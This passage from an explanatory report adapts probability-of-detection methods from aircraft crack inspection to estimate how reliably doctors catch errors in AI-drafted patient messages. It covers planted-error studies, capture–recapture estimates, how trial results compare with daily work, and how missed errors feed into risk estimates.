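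If the pharmacists still disagree about a draft, the hospital would do better to keep it in the test, leave it out of the main curve and report the doctors' responses to it separately. The hospital could instead exclude the draft, as Dong and colleagues did with planted scores on which the experts had no clear consensus. That would make the answer key more reliable but remove the borderline cases that doctors may find hardest.

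Mislabelled drafts can create a ceiling that does not exist. Suppose doctors catch 98% of real errors at *x* = 8 and object to 5% of correct doses, but one in ten of the planted "errors" is in fact correct. The measured catch rate is then

0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 5% ≈ 89%.

Because of mistakes in the answer key, the hospital would wrongly conclude that its doctors cannot catch 90% of even the largest errors. Unnoticed errors in the supposedly clean drafts also inflate the measured false-call rate. If 5% of these drafts contain a real error that doctors catch 60% of the time, a true false-call rate of 4% will appear to be 6.8%. Wrong values of *x*, such as noisy panel scores, usually make the curve too flat.

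### Simulated flaws and AI-written errors

Engineers have also looked for cheaper ways to obtain test flaws. In model-assisted POD, they replace some or all of the physical specimens with simulations, as in the weld study.

Such a study can be only as reliable as its simulator. In one of the checks Xia and colleagues describe, the simulator's predictions agreed with measurements on aluminium to within about 2%, and leaving out scattered X-rays made little difference to that comparison. But in thick steel or nickel, about half the X-rays reaching the detector can be scattered, so a simulator that ignored them would make flaws look clearer than they would in a real image.

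Another method starts from real flaws. In *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning*, Virkkunen, Koskinen and colleagues (2019) recorded the ultrasonic signals of three real cracks in a steel pipe. They used software to extract the signals, weaken them to imitate smaller cracks and insert them elsewhere in the scan. They then used the altered scans to train an AI system to detect cracks. Because the system might learn to recognise traces of the insertion instead of the crack, they also copied some crack-free patches from one place to another.

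AI-written errors are the closest equivalent for text. A language model can write hundreds of patient messages and replies in an afternoon, and change the dose in some of them. The hospital then has to check three things:

1. *The edit made the intended error and no other.* Software can confirm that only the dose has changed. Zubeldia and colleagues ran a mechanical check of this kind on every error an AI model planted in their scientific papers, and had the model try again if the edit failed.
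2. *The editing left no clue.* If the model rewrites the sentence around a wrong dose, it should rewrite the same sentence in some clean drafts without changing the dose. These drafts do the same job as the copied crack-free patches.
3. *Planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones with the same x.* No physical law can confirm this, so the hospital has to compare the doctors' catch rates on both.

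The third check is the hardest because it requires a supply of real errors. Suppose the hospital collects 60 real dose errors from its AI system's drafts and matches each with a planted error of similar size. If doctors catch about half of each kind, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 18 percentage points either way. This comparison could show that the planted errors are much too easy, but it would usually miss a difference of 10 points.

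### Why review logs are not enough

A hospital that already uses AI drafts will have thousands of records of doctors editing them. Like NASA's bolt-hole records, these edits show which errors people caught but not which ones they missed.

*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (Gadrich and Katriel, 2017) shows that one inspector's counts cannot separate the detection rate from the number of defects. If doctors corrected 100 wrong doses in the drafts last month, they may have caught 80% of 125 or 20% of 500. More months of the same log would not show which.

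Engineers can sometimes work out which cracks inspectors missed. The Dutch air force's maintenance system records the cracks that inspectors find in F-16 aircraft, but not the ones they miss. Heida and Grooteman (1998), in *Airframe inspection reliability using field inspection data*, describe how to infer the misses from the known rate of crack growth. If inspectors find a 4 mm crack and the growth curve shows it was 2.5 mm long at the previous inspection, the analysts add a miss at 2.5 mm. But only a few of about 65 inspection points had enough cracks for this.

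A probability-of-detection curve needs data on the cracks that inspectors missed as well as those they found. In one set of test data that Heida and Grooteman analysed, 90% of the cracks found were shorter than about 3.8 mm, but a90, the crack length with a 90% probability of detection, was 2.4 mm. The 3.8 mm figure depends on which cracks were present, so it doesn't measure how well inspectors detect cracks.

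A wrong dose doesn't grow as a crack does, so a hospital can't work backwards in the same way. It may learn that a reviewer missed an error when a pharmacist or patient questions the dose, but errors found this way are probably the more noticeable ones.

Rechecking the drafts afterwards provides more information. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker on 1,570 AI drafts and found 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 that clinicians had used and 0.69 in the 1,438 they had not. Clinicians thus tended to avoid drafts with more errors. But some subtle errors, including failures to tell the patient to seek urgent care, were slightly more common in the drafts they used. The comparison cannot give a catch rate, because clinicians may have rejected a draft for other reasons or corrected the error before sending. The automated checker could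 also have missed some errors.

### Estimating the misses from two reviewers

If two people check the same drafts separately, the overlap between the errors they find roughly indicates how many both missed. This is capture–recapture estimation, which ecologists developed to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see what share of a second catch carries the mark.

Suppose two doctors check the same batch of drafts. Each finds 100 errors, and 68 of these are the same. The second doctor has found 68 of the first doctor's 100 errors, which suggests a catch rate of 68%. If the second doctor catches 68% of all errors, and that comes to 100, the total must be

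100 × 100 / 68 ≈ 147.

Together the doctors found 132 different errors, so about 15 seem to have escaped both.

The calculation assumes that the doctors' results are independent, so that an error one of them missed is no harder than average for the other. Now suppose the drafts actually contain 200 errors, half of them easy and half hard. Each doctor catches 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, which again makes 100 errors each. The number that both find is

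100 × 0.8² + 100 × 0.2² = 64 + 4 = 68.

The hospital sees the same counts as before, but 68 errors got past both doctors instead of 15, and the true catch rate is 50%, not 68%. The overlap consists almost entirely of easy errors, so an estimate based on it overstates the doctors' catch rate.

Planted errors show how large this bias can be in practice. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by the same AI model found 42.7% of the errors between them, or about 64. On average, 52.2% of the errors found by either of two such reviews were found by both, which would be about 33 of the 64. If each review found the same number, about 49, capture–recapture gives a total of about 71, less than half the real total of 150. An unequal split would make the estimate lower. Someone without the answer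 key would have put the catch rate of a single review at about 69%, when it was about 32%.

When a different model did the second review, the pair found more errors, with less overlap. The same calculation then gives roughly 98 to 108 errors, which is closer but still far too low. A doctor and a pharmacist might give a better estimate than two doctors, if they don't tend to miss the same errors.

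More complex versions of the method relax some of its assumptions. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts these versions into four types, by whether errors differ in how easy they are to find and whether reviewers differ in skill. The calculation above allows for differences between reviewers but not between errors. Two reviewers produce three counts (errors found by the first alone, by the second alone and by both), which are just enough to estimate the total and the two catch rates. Estimating how much the errors differ requires more reviewers. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four reviewers as the minimum for useful results in software inspection. Adding reviewers does not help with errors that none of them can recognise, because those errors never appear in any count.

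False calls, by contrast, raise the estimate. If one doctor reports 20 errors that aren't real, the other will seldom report the same ones, so the overlap becomes a smaller share of the findings and the estimated total goes up. Someone therefore has to confirm each reported error before the hospital calculates the total.

A hospital that has run the planted-error study can test capture–recapture on its own doctors, since two of them read each faulty draft. If the method estimates 180 planted errors when there were 240, it underestimates the total for these doctors and this kind of error, and the hospital can treat the estimates from live drafts as minimums.

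## Would a curve measured in a trial hold in daily work?

A curve from the hospital's planted-error study would probably overstate how often doctors catch errors in daily work. The doctors in the study know they are being tested, and the errors are artificial. Engineers faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when the US Air Force took cracked specimens to its bases to learn how well inspectors there found cracks.

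### "Have Cracks, Will Travel"

Staff from Lockheed-Georgia carried pieces of fatigue-damaged aircraft structure from site to site and had local inspectors examine them with standard methods. The sites were five maintenance depots and 15 air bases, according to Forney (2006) in *Nondestructive Evaluation Technology Initiatives Program II (NTIP II)*. Berens and Hovey report that the programme produced about 22,000 inspections of 174 cracks, with as many as 107 inspectors examining the same crack.

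The inspectors did much worse than the Air Force had assumed. Forney reports that the smallest cracks they found even half the time were up to ten times too large. The crack sizes the Air Force specified for design came from a broad assessment of inspection before 1974. Berens and Hovey (1984), in *Flaw Detection Reliability Criteria*, describe those sizes as only vaguely related to what inspections could achieve.

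For their 1981 simulations, Berens and Hovey fitted curves to three sets of the programme's results that they chose as typical. The curves have an a90 of about 20, 25 and 30 mm. The middle one is very flat, reaching 50% at about 2 mm but 90% only at 25 mm. When they simulated repeated tests of an inspection with this curve, half of the a90/95 values exceeded 71 mm and a tenth exceeded 380 mm. They concluded that a90/95 was of limited practical use for evaluating inspections. If doctors' curves are this flat in daily work, a90/95 will be of limited use to a hospital too.

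Even these results may flatter the inspectors, who knew they were in a study. Every site received the same recorded briefing with slides.

A similar study at two engine depots, completed by 1984, found a smaller shortfall. Forney attributes the difference mainly to the more controlled conditions in which inspectors examine engine parts.

Engineers' reference values still differ between good conditions and ordinary ones. AFGROW's *NDI Methods Summary* gives an approximate limit of 0.03 to 0.04 inch (0.8 to 1.0 mm) for manual eddy-current inspection by well-trained people in a good production environment. AFLCMC's *In-Service Inspection Crack Size Assumptions for Metallic Structures* (2018), an Air Force bulletin, sets a90/95 at 0.25 inch (6.4 mm) for manual inspection of a flat aluminium surface on aircraft in service.

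### NASA's 50-year-old flaw sizes

NASA publishes a standard flaw size for each common inspection method. Engineers assume a part may have a flaw of this size in the worst place. Inspectors who work to the standard size don't have to pass an individual detection test. Parker, Koshti and colleagues (2023), in *NASA NDE Fracture Critical Detectable Flaw Sizes History and Methodology*, traced the sizes for penetrant and X-ray inspection to a 1973 study for the Space Shuttle. In that study, five to seven inspectors per method examined 420 fatigue cracks in aluminium specimens. The aim was to find the size at which 95% of inspectors would have a POD of at least 90%, with 95% confidence.

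The cracks were too easy to find because technicians had etched the specimens with chemicals after growing the cracks. On about three quarters of the specimens, etching removed 0.002 inch (0.05 mm) of metal, and many of the cracks became visible to anyone who looked closely. Etching is a normal step before penetrant inspection, but eddy-current and X-ray inspections don't require it, so the results for those methods may not apply to ordinary parts. The study also had no specimens without cracks, so it couldn't measure false calls.

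The crack sizes also did not adequately cover the range in which inspectors go from missing most cracks to finding most of them, and some of the published values required extrapolation.

The statistical method made matters worse by grouping cracks of very different sizes. The analyst looked for the largest group of consecutive sizes that passed a 90% test and reported the smallest crack in that group as the detectable size. One group included cracks from 0.017 to 0.178 inch deep (0.4 to 4.5 mm). Suppose an inspector finds all 83 cracks longer than 2 mm and 15 of the 20 between 1 and 2 mm. That is 98 out of 103, just enough to pass. The method would report a detectable size of about 1 mm, although the inspector missed a quarter of the cracks between 1 and 2 mm.

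Parker and colleagues reanalysed the 1973 results with modern methods and found that most of the standard sizes were too small. For X-rays, the size rose from 70% to 83% of the part's thickness. Penetrant inspection was an exception, because a mistake with a square root in 1973 had made its standard size larger. The reanalysis still uses data from the etched cracks, so even 83% may be too low for unetched parts.

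NASA knows of no failure that resulted from these sizes. This is only weak evidence that the sizes were right, because a part fails this way only if it contains a large crack, the inspector misses it, and the crack grows enough to break the part. A hospital could likewise use an inflated catch rate for years without noticing, particularly if nobody remembered how the test errors were made.

### Estimating detection from maintenance records

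Maintenance records describe real flaws and ordinary inspections, so they avoid both problems of a trial. Heida and Grooteman, of the Dutch aerospace laboratory, used them to estimate a curve for one part of the F-16 fuselage. The records contained 28 cracks on 27 aircraft. The researchers used the predicted rate of crack growth to work backwards and infer that earlier inspections had missed cracks 36 times. They estimated an a90 of 0.093 inch (2.4 mm), close to the 0.10 inch that the Dutch air force already assumed. Many people had thought the air force's value was very cautious, but it appears to have been realistic.

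The estimate is based on little evidence about large cracks. Only eight of the 64 results concern cracks longer than 0.05 inch (1.3 mm), and four of those are misses. Most other inspection points on the aircraft had even less data. Some had been inspected only once or at long intervals, some had almost no cracks, and some records were incomplete. Heida and Grooteman proposed a NATO working group to combine records from several air forces.

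They also assumed that leaving out cracks nobody had found yet would have little effect on the curve's shape. A NATO group later rejected this assumption. For example, suppose 100 aircraft each have one crack that doesn't grow, and every inspection finds half of the remaining cracks. The first inspection finds 50 cracks and the second finds 25. The analysts infer that the first inspection missed those 25, so they count 75 hits and 25 misses, a POD of 75%. But 25 cracks are still in the aircraft, and inspectors have missed each of them twice. Adding those 50 misses brings the POD down to the correct 50%.

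*Determination of nondestructive inspection reliability using field or production data* describes another approach, in which engineers cut up selected parts and compare the flaws inside with the signals that inspectors had used to accept or reject them. A hospital could similarly have pharmacists check a random sample of signed letters against patients' records. This would be slow if errors were rare. If one signed letter in 200 contained a wrong dose, the pharmacists would have to check about 12,000 letters to find 60 missed errors.

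### Trying harder in a test

In the mammogram experiment, radiologists missed more than twice as many of the planted cancers during normal work as in the laboratory. They may have done better in the laboratory partly because they knew they were being tested, but cancers were also far more common there. Time may matter too. Parker and colleagues warn that inspectors without a time limit may spend longer on a specimen than they would on a real part, and recommend realistic session lengths.

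A hospital can check for this difference without planting errors in live work. Its study already records how long doctors spend on each draft and whether they open the medication list, and it could record the same things during normal work. Suppose a wrong dose is visible only to doctors who open the list, and they catch 90% of such errors when they do. If they open the list for 95% of drafts in the study but only 60% at work, their catch rate falls from about 86% to 54%. The curve's ceiling would fall in the same proportion.

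### Planted and natural errors

The etched cracks were real fatigue cracks, but their preparation had made some of them easier to see. For new studies, Parker and colleagues recommend naturally occurring or laboratory-grown cracks rather than machined notches, because cracks vary more realistically.

A planted dose error can be easier to catch than a real one, even if it looks natural, because whatever caused the real error may also mislead the doctor. An AI system might copy the wrong dose because the patient's record lists both an old prescription and a new one. A doctor who checks the draft may find the old prescription first and conclude that the dose is right. If a researcher instead changes a dose at random, nothing in the record supports the wrong number.

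Reusing the AI system's own mistakes would reduce this problem. When a pharmacist finds a wrong dose in a draft, the hospital could keep the draft with an anonymized copy of the relevant record, and later give both to other doctors to review. This collection would still contain too few of the errors that pharmacists also overlook.

### When the AI system changes

If a new version of the AI system changes only the mix of error sizes, the hospital can keep its curve and recalculate the average catch rate. But the new version's errors may also be harder to catch than old ones of the same size.

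Suppose the old version of the AI sometimes doubled a dose for no apparent reason, while the new one makes fewer mistakes but sometimes copies a discontinued prescription for twice the current dose. Both errors have the same value on the axis, but the second matches an entry in the patient's record and will probably be harder to catch. The old curve would then overestimate how often doctors catch it. Doctors may also check less carefully if they hear that the new version is more accurate.

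AFLCMC sets detailed conditions for using its assumed crack sizes. For eddy-current inspection, the inspector must be able to see the area without a mirror and have enough room to move the probe freely. Anyone who wants to assume a smaller crack size must justify it, normally with a capability test. When inspectors miss a significant crack, engineers investigate the cause and use the findings to revise the assumptions where appropriate. A group meets every year to update the document.

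A hospital could attach similar conditions to its curve, naming the version of the AI system, its instructions, the letter template and the software that displays the record. The hospital would retest if any of these changed. It could start with a small retest, using 60 new errors of the kinds the new version makes. If the old curve predicts that doctors will catch 70% of them, the 95% interval for the new result will extend about 12 percentage points either way. A retest of this size would usually reveal a fall to 50%, but it could easily miss a fall to 65%. Until the retest is complete, the hospital has no measured catch rate for the new version.

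### Planting errors in live work

Airports test their X-ray screeners during normal work with a method called threat image projection. The software stores X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs, and occasionally adds one to the image of a passenger's bag. Each object that X-rays pass through weakens them, so the software can combine the two images by multiplying them. If part of a bag lets through 40% of the X-rays and a gun lets through 10%, that part of the combined image shows 4%. Some systems instead display a stored image of a whole bag that already contains a threat.

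The screener presses a button to report a threat. If the threat was artificial, a message appears, and the screener checks the real bag before letting it through. A message also appears if the screener misses an artificial threat. The airport therefore continually records hits and misses from people who know that tests happen but not when.

Airports have used these results to evaluate training. Schwaninger, Hofer and Wetter reported in 2007 that computer-based training improved screeners' detection of projected threats at work, including threats that had not appeared in the training. Results for individual screeners are harder to interpret. In a 2005 study of such results, Hofer and Schwaninger advised airports to combine data over time, maintain a large, representative library of threats, and allow for the angle of the object, the clutter in the bag and anything covering the threat. A screener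 who sees five projected threats per shift needs 20 shifts to see 100. If the screener catches 80 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate still extends about 8 percentage points either way.

Screeners can also learn to recognise the images in a small library, or notice that an inserted object doesn't fit naturally with the rest of the bag's contents. Projection makes threats more common and gives screeners frequent feedback, and both can change how readily they report a threat. The results therefore apply to screeners working with the projection system on, and might overstate how well they would detect threats with it off.

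A hospital could plant wrong doses in its live queue of AI-drafted replies in much the same way. If doctors reviewed 2,000 drafts a week and one in 50 contained a planted error, the hospital would collect 40 results a week and reach 240, the number of errors in the proposed study, in six weeks. The small retest of 60 errors after a new release would take about a week and a half. Of the studies described so far, the mammogram experiment is the closest precedent, because none of those on AI output planted errors in live work.

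### If a planted error reaches a patient

A wrong dose planted in a real reply could reach a patient, whereas a projected gun exists only on the screen and can't get onto an aircraft. The hospital would need software that keeps the original draft, stops any reply that still contains the planted error and shows the doctor what they missed. The doctor would then have to review the original draft, because it may contain an error of its own.

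Even a very reliable safeguard would occasionally fail. If the hospital planted 40 errors a week and doctors missed 30% of them, the doctors would try to send 12. If the software failed to stop one in 1,000 of those, a patient would receive a planted wrong dose about once every 83 weeks. The software also can't stop a wrong dose that a doctor reads to the patient over the phone before pressing "send", or copies into another document.

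Fictional patients are safer because no real person can receive the reply. They resemble the stored images of whole bags. The hospital would still have to keep prescriptions and test orders for fictional patients out of its real systems. Fictional patients work best when a group of doctors shares one queue, since a doctor who reads messages only from familiar patients would notice a stranger.

If the hospital does plant errors in real replies, it could limit them to drugs for which a wrong dose would do little harm. But doctors may check dangerous drugs more carefully, so the results might not apply to those drugs. Fictional patients would be the better way to test the most dangerous errors.

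### What a trial curve can still show

A trial can show that a review process is inadequate even if it doesn't establish the exact catch rate in daily work. Suppose the hospital needs doctors to catch 90% of doubled doses, and in the trial they catch 70%, with a 95% interval from 62% to 77%. If they do no better at work, the process fails. A trial result of 96% would be much less informative, because the rate at work could be far lower.

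The hospital can use the curve as an upper bound only if the trial was at least as easy as daily work. The doctors must have had enough time and the same records they have at work, and the planted errors must have been no harder to catch than natural ones. A doctor who knows a patient well may spot a wrong dose at work that would look plausible for a fictional patient. The hospital should also use the upper end of the interval, 77% in this example, rather than the estimate of 70%, which could be too low by chance.

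A trial can also compare two review procedures, such as showing the medication list beside the draft or keeping it behind a link. The two groups of doctors should be similar and should review drafts with the same errors under the same conditions. If doctors try equally hard with both procedures, and become less careful by about the same amount in daily work, the procedure that catches more errors in the trial will probably catch more in daily work too, even if both catch rates fall.

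The comparison is less reliable when one procedure depends more on the doctor's effort. In a trial, nearly every doctor may click the link, so the two procedures look equally good. On a busy afternoon, many may skip it, and the visible list would have an advantage that the trial did not show. The hospital could retest both procedures with a time limit, or plant errors in live work for a few weeks under each one. It would also need to plant errors in live work or audit signed letters before using the trial's catch rate to estimate the rate in daily work.

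## What could a reviewer curve contribute to a risk estimate?

Engineers use a single crack size from the POD curve to set the interval between inspections, and the whole curve to estimate how many dangerous cracks an inspection will miss. A hospital could use a reviewer curve to estimate how much harm will result from the AI errors its doctors miss, though it has little use for an inspection interval.

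### Two chances to find a growing crack

The U.S. Air Force's *Damage Tolerance Inspection Methodology for Slow Crack Growth Metallic Structure* (2012) sets the next inspection at half the time a crack just below the detectable size would take to become critical. AFLCMC tells engineers to use a90/95 as the detectable size. For risk assessments, engineers instead derive the probability-of-detection curve from a50 and a90. For manual eddy-current inspection of flat aluminium, AFLCMC's values are 0.25 inch for a90/95, 0.20 inch for a90 and 0.10 inch for a50.

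Suppose a crack in such a surface doubles in length every 2,000 flight hours and breaks the part at 1 inch. A 0.25-inch crack would take 4,000 hours to reach that length, so the next inspection is due after 2,000. If inspectors miss the crack today, it will be 0.5 inch long when they return. The table uses a logit curve in ln *a* that passes through AFLCMC's a50 and a90.

| Inspection | Crack length | Chance of a miss |
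|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.25 inch | 5.2% |
| After 2,000 hours | 0.5 inch | 0.6% |
| Both | | 0.03% |

About one such crack in 3,200 would escape both inspections, compared with about one in 370 if the crack had stayed at 0.25 inch. These figures assume the two inspection results are independent. Some cracks are hard to see for their size at every inspection, so the real risk is higher.

Less thorough inspections need more chances to find a crack before the structure fails. According to AFGROW's *Required Periods Of Safe Damage Growth*, a structure must survive crack growth for twice the planned interval between depot inspections, or five times the interval between visual checks made while walking around the aircraft. In civil aviation, the FAA asks for a high probability of detecting fatigue damage before the structure's remaining strength falls below a specified value. A series of inspections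 can reach that probability even if no single inspection does.

### From the curve to a probability of failure

To estimate risk, engineers can run the whole curve through a simulation. Tuegel (2020), in *Aircraft Structural Reliability and Risk Analysis Handbook*, simulated 12,000 cracked parts and paused after 5,000 flight hours for an inspection. For each part, the computer calculates the POD at the crack's current size, *c* inches, from

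POD(*c*) = 13,000*c*⁵ / (1 + 13,000*c*⁵).

The computer then draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is no higher than the POD, the inspection finds the crack, and the computer draws a new, usually much smaller crack size to represent the repaired part. Otherwise, the crack continues to grow from its current size. The share of parts that have broken by any later flight is the estimated probability of failure by that flight.

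A simpler calculation comes from Berens and Hovey. The probability that a part still contains a crack longer than *a* after an inspection is

*H*(*a*) = ∫ₐ^∞ [1 − POD(*x*)] *f*(*x*) d*x*,

where *f*(*x*) describes the sizes of the cracks before the inspection. Engineers therefore need to know which cracks the parts contain as well as how well inspectors find them. Berens and Hovey had very little information about crack sizes. They recommended assuming that large flaws were spread evenly between zero and the critical size, which they considered generally cautious.

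### One review, or several?

An AI-drafted letter usually gets one review, and a wrong dose that the doctor misses does not become easier to see over time, as a growing crack does. If doctors miss 5.2% of such errors, 5.2% get through, compared with 0.03% of the cracks in the example.

An error that spreads through a long task is more like a crack. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps, reads a patient's weight as 7 kg instead of 70 kg. It uses that weight to calculate a dose, orders the drug and then writes the care plan. A nurse checks the work after each of these steps. The nurse has a 20% chance of noticing the problem at the first check, 40% at the second and 70% at the third, because more of the output looks wrong each time. If the checks are independent, the error gets past all three about 14% of the time (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3). However, the patient may receive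 the wrong dose before the third check, whereas a crack rarely does harm until it is close to critical size.

Seeing more steps helps a reviewer only if they can see how the steps fit together. *SEAM* (2026) tested AI agents on computer tasks whose danger emerged only from information on several screens. Two people judging single pages found only in the harmful versions saw a risk in 2 of 144 judgments, but they recognised the risk in all 141 harmful tasks when shown the whole task. The danger came from the request rather than from an AI mistake, but a reviewer who approves an agent's work one screen at a time could miss a spreading error for the same reason.

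Engineers who monitor structures with permanent sensors can measure detection over time. *Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) describes recording each crack's length at the first reading above the detection threshold. If those lengths follow a normal distribution, the POD at any length is the share of the distribution below that length. A hospital could similarly record the step at which a reviewer first notices each planted error. The catch rate by step five would be the number of errors noticed by then divided by the total number planted, including any that nobody ever noticed.

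### The harm from escaped errors

For output that gets one review, the expected harm is

*N* ∬ *f*(*x*, *s*) · *s* · [1 − POD(*x*)] d*x* d*s*.

The double integral multiplies how common each kind of error is by the harm it does and the chance that reviewers miss it, then adds up the results.

| Term | Meaning | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | The number of errors the AI system makes in, say, a month | An audit of its drafts before review |
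| *x* | The salience measure | A measurement of each error in the audit |
| *s* | Severity: the harm an error does if it escapes | Experts' ratings, or what happened to patients |
| *f*(*x*, *s*) | How the errors are distributed over combinations of salience and severity | The same audit |
| POD(*x*) | The share of errors of salience *x* that reviewers correct | A planted-error study of the reviewers |

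Only the last row requires a test of the doctors. For that row, the hospital should use the rate at which they correct errors, not the rate at which they object. The hospital also needs to measure severity in a unit that can be added up, such as extra days in hospital. If it doesn't want to put a rash and a death on one scale, it can count the escaped errors at each level of severity separately.

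*AI and Human Oversight* (2025) lists similar factors for judging the consequences of a wrong AI-based decision: the severity of the harm, its probability, and whether someone can detect the error before it does harm. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested AI systems on medical consultations and found potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Most of the severe errors were omissions. These figures help estimate *N* and *s*, but a hospital would still have to measure how noticeable the errors were, which is harder for omissions.

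In the formula, doctors' chance of catching an error depends only on its salience. If they check dangerous drugs more carefully than harmless ones, the hospital needs a curve that also depends on severity, POD(*x*, *s*). The formula also leaves out false calls. Bismut and Straub point to an argument that risk-based decisions should include them. The hospital could add the product of the number of correct items, the false-call rate and the cost of each needless query.

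A better AI system may also change how carefully doctors check. In a theoretical model by Lijo, a worker spends as long checking each draft as the expected loss from a missed error justifies. In one example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 minutes to repair, but causes a loss of 600 minutes if it escapes. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the worker should check each one for about 12 minutes. If only 1% do, the worker should check each one for less than a minute. Errors escape in about 0.85% of drafts in both cases. A hospital that assumed the curve stayed the same would expect escaped errors to fall tenfold, but would see no fall if its doctors behaved as the model predicts.

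### When the average looks good

Suppose an AI system makes 50 errors in a month. Forty are obvious but harmless, such as misspelled headings, and doctors correct 90% of them. Ten are subtle and serious, such as plausible wrong doses, and doctors correct 30% of them.

| Kind of error | Number | Catch rate | Caught | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous and harmless | 40 | 90% | 36 | 4 |
| Subtle and serious | 10 | 30% | 3 | 7 |
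| All errors | 50 | 78% | 39 | 11 |

The average catch rate is 78%, yet seven of the ten serious errors escape. If a harmless error has a severity of 0 and a serious one has a severity of 1, the expected harm is

40 × 0 × 0.10 + 10 × 1 × 0.70 = 7.

An analyst who applied the 78% average to every error would expect only 10 × 0.22, or 2.2, serious errors to escape. In general, the expected harm is

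*N*[*s̄*(1 − *P̄*) − Cov(*s*, POD)],

where *s̄* is the average severity of the errors, *P̄* is the average catch rate, and the covariance describes whether doctors catch severe errors more or less often than mild ones. An average catch rate gives the right answer only if the covariance is zero. Here it is −0.096, which adds 50 × 0.096, or 4.8, to the 2.2.

The average can also make two different improvements look equal. If the hospital buys a spellchecker and doctors correct all 40 harmless errors, the average catch rate rises to 86%, but doctors still miss seven serious errors. If the hospital instead puts the medication list beside the draft and doctors correct seven of the ten serious errors, the average also rises to 86%, but they miss only three.

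### Constant catch rates in practice

Analysts often have no curve and assume one catch rate for every error. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated the review of benefit decisions in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. From October 2027, states must pay part of benefit costs if wrong payments reach 6% of the total. In the simulation, an AI system flags possible mistakes before the state pays, and an experienced reviewer checks each flag.

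The simulated AI system flags 80% of the errors that leave a trace in the case file, and reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags. Each correction is independent of the others. In 27 jurisdictions (26 states and the District of Columbia), the error rate started at 6% or more. Chohlas-Wood counted how many of them would fall below 6% if reviewers corrected a larger or smaller share of the flagged errors.

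| Flagged errors that reviewers correct | AI flags only | AI flags, then ordinary checks of unflagged cases |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 | 24 |
| 80% | 19 | 26 |
| 100% | 21 | 27 |

If the reviewer fails to correct an error in a flagged case, nobody searches that case again, so even the combined method depends on the reviewer's catch rate. The simulation varies this rate but does not make it depend on the size or type of the error.

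It does use something like a curve for the AI system, which can flag unreported income only if the case file contains some sign of it. Changing which types of error the AI system could detect moved the result for AI flags alone from 14 to 27 jurisdictions, a much wider range than 17 to 21. Differences between types of error might matter for reviewers too.

The public records behind the simulation already contain the cause and dollar value of each error, so a reviewer curve would be fairly easy to add. In a made-up example, the AI system flags 80 errors of $100 and 20 of $600. Before review, 9.8% of the state's benefit payments are wrong, and the flagged errors account for 5 percentage points of that. The table compares three groups of reviewers who all correct 80 of the 100 errors.

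| Reviewers | $100 errors corrected | $600 errors corrected | Share of flagged dollars corrected | Payment error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good at both | 64 | 16 | 80% | 5.8% |
| Better at large errors | 62 | 18 | 85% | 5.6% |
| Worse at large errors | 68 | 12 | 70% | 6.3% |

The state would have to pay in the last case, even though its reviewers had the same average catch rate. Reviewers could plausibly be worse at catching large errors. They can check a mistyped wage against a payslip, but they may struggle to work out who belongs to a household, and a mistake there can change the benefit by much more.

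A constant rate may still be good enough for choosing between methods. In every variation Chohlas-Wood tried, the combined method cost less than reviewing cases by risk score alone in most jurisdictions where both worked. Varying the rate from 60% to 100% would cover the three groups in the table, but not the hospital in the earlier example, where doctors correct only 30% of the serious errors.

Assuming the same loss for every escaped error causes a similar problem. Lijo calculates how large that loss can be before an AI tool stops being worthwhile. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks is worthwhile only if the loss from an escaped error is less than 600 minutes. That loss should be estimated from the errors that escape, which may be worse than average. In the hospital example, 20% of all errors are serious, but 64% of the escaped ones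 are.

### What a90/95 could support

A safety argument sets out the evidence that a system is safe enough to use. Suppose a planted-error study puts a90/95 at six times the usual maximum dose. The hospital could then claim in its safety argument, with 95% confidence, that its doctors correct at least 90% of dose errors of that size under the study's conditions. It would have no such evidence for smaller errors, including wrong doses that look ordinary, and would need another safeguard for those, such as software that compares each draft with the medication list.

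The hospital could not tell from the figure how many errors escape. If the AI system made 1,000 dose errors of this size, up to 100 could get through without contradicting the claim. Berens and Hovey say structural reliability requires a POD of 99.999% or more. According to AFGROW, there is no real interest in the crack length that inspectors find only 90% of the time. The Air Force's guidance uses 90% and 95% because higher values would have required much larger tests.

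A smaller a90/95 can lead to a riskier decision. In an example from Berens and Hovey, an inspection has an a90/95 of 0.050 inch, and the chance that a crack longer than that remains afterwards is 35 in a million. If a better inspection has an a90/95 of 0.025 inch and engineers lower the crack size they assume to match, the chance that a longer crack remains rises to 5,000 in a million, because small cracks are much more common. To keep the original risk, they could lower the assumed size only to 0.046 inch. For the same reason, a hospital could not justify dropping another safeguard just because its doctors' a90/95 had improved.

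Because a90/95 can also vary widely between tests of the same inspection, Berens and Hovey suggest using the lower confidence bound for the whole curve in the risk calculation. If the hospital's estimated detection rate for subtle errors were 30% but the lower bound were 15%, using the bound would mean planning for reviewers to miss 8.5 serious errors a month instead of seven.

### Does a curve give false confidence?

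A fitted curve can make a guess look like a measurement. Tuegel invented the POD equation in the simulation to produce interesting results, and warns readers not to use it for a real aircraft. Someone who saw only the equation would not know that. A hospital manager who reads that "7.0 serious errors a month" will go undetected might not realise that the figure combines a small audit, a few experts' opinions and a trial with fictional patients. The manager might then remove a safeguard that the hospital still needs.

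A risk estimate that leaves out the curve still depends on an assumption about reviewers. Treating every signed letter as safe means predicting that none of the ten serious errors will escape. Suppose the hospital knows only that its doctors catch between 10% and 60% of subtle errors. It should then expect between four and nine of the ten to escape. That range is wide, but it excludes both zero and the 2.2 predicted from the average catch rate, and it shows that the hospital needs safeguards beyond a doctor's signature.

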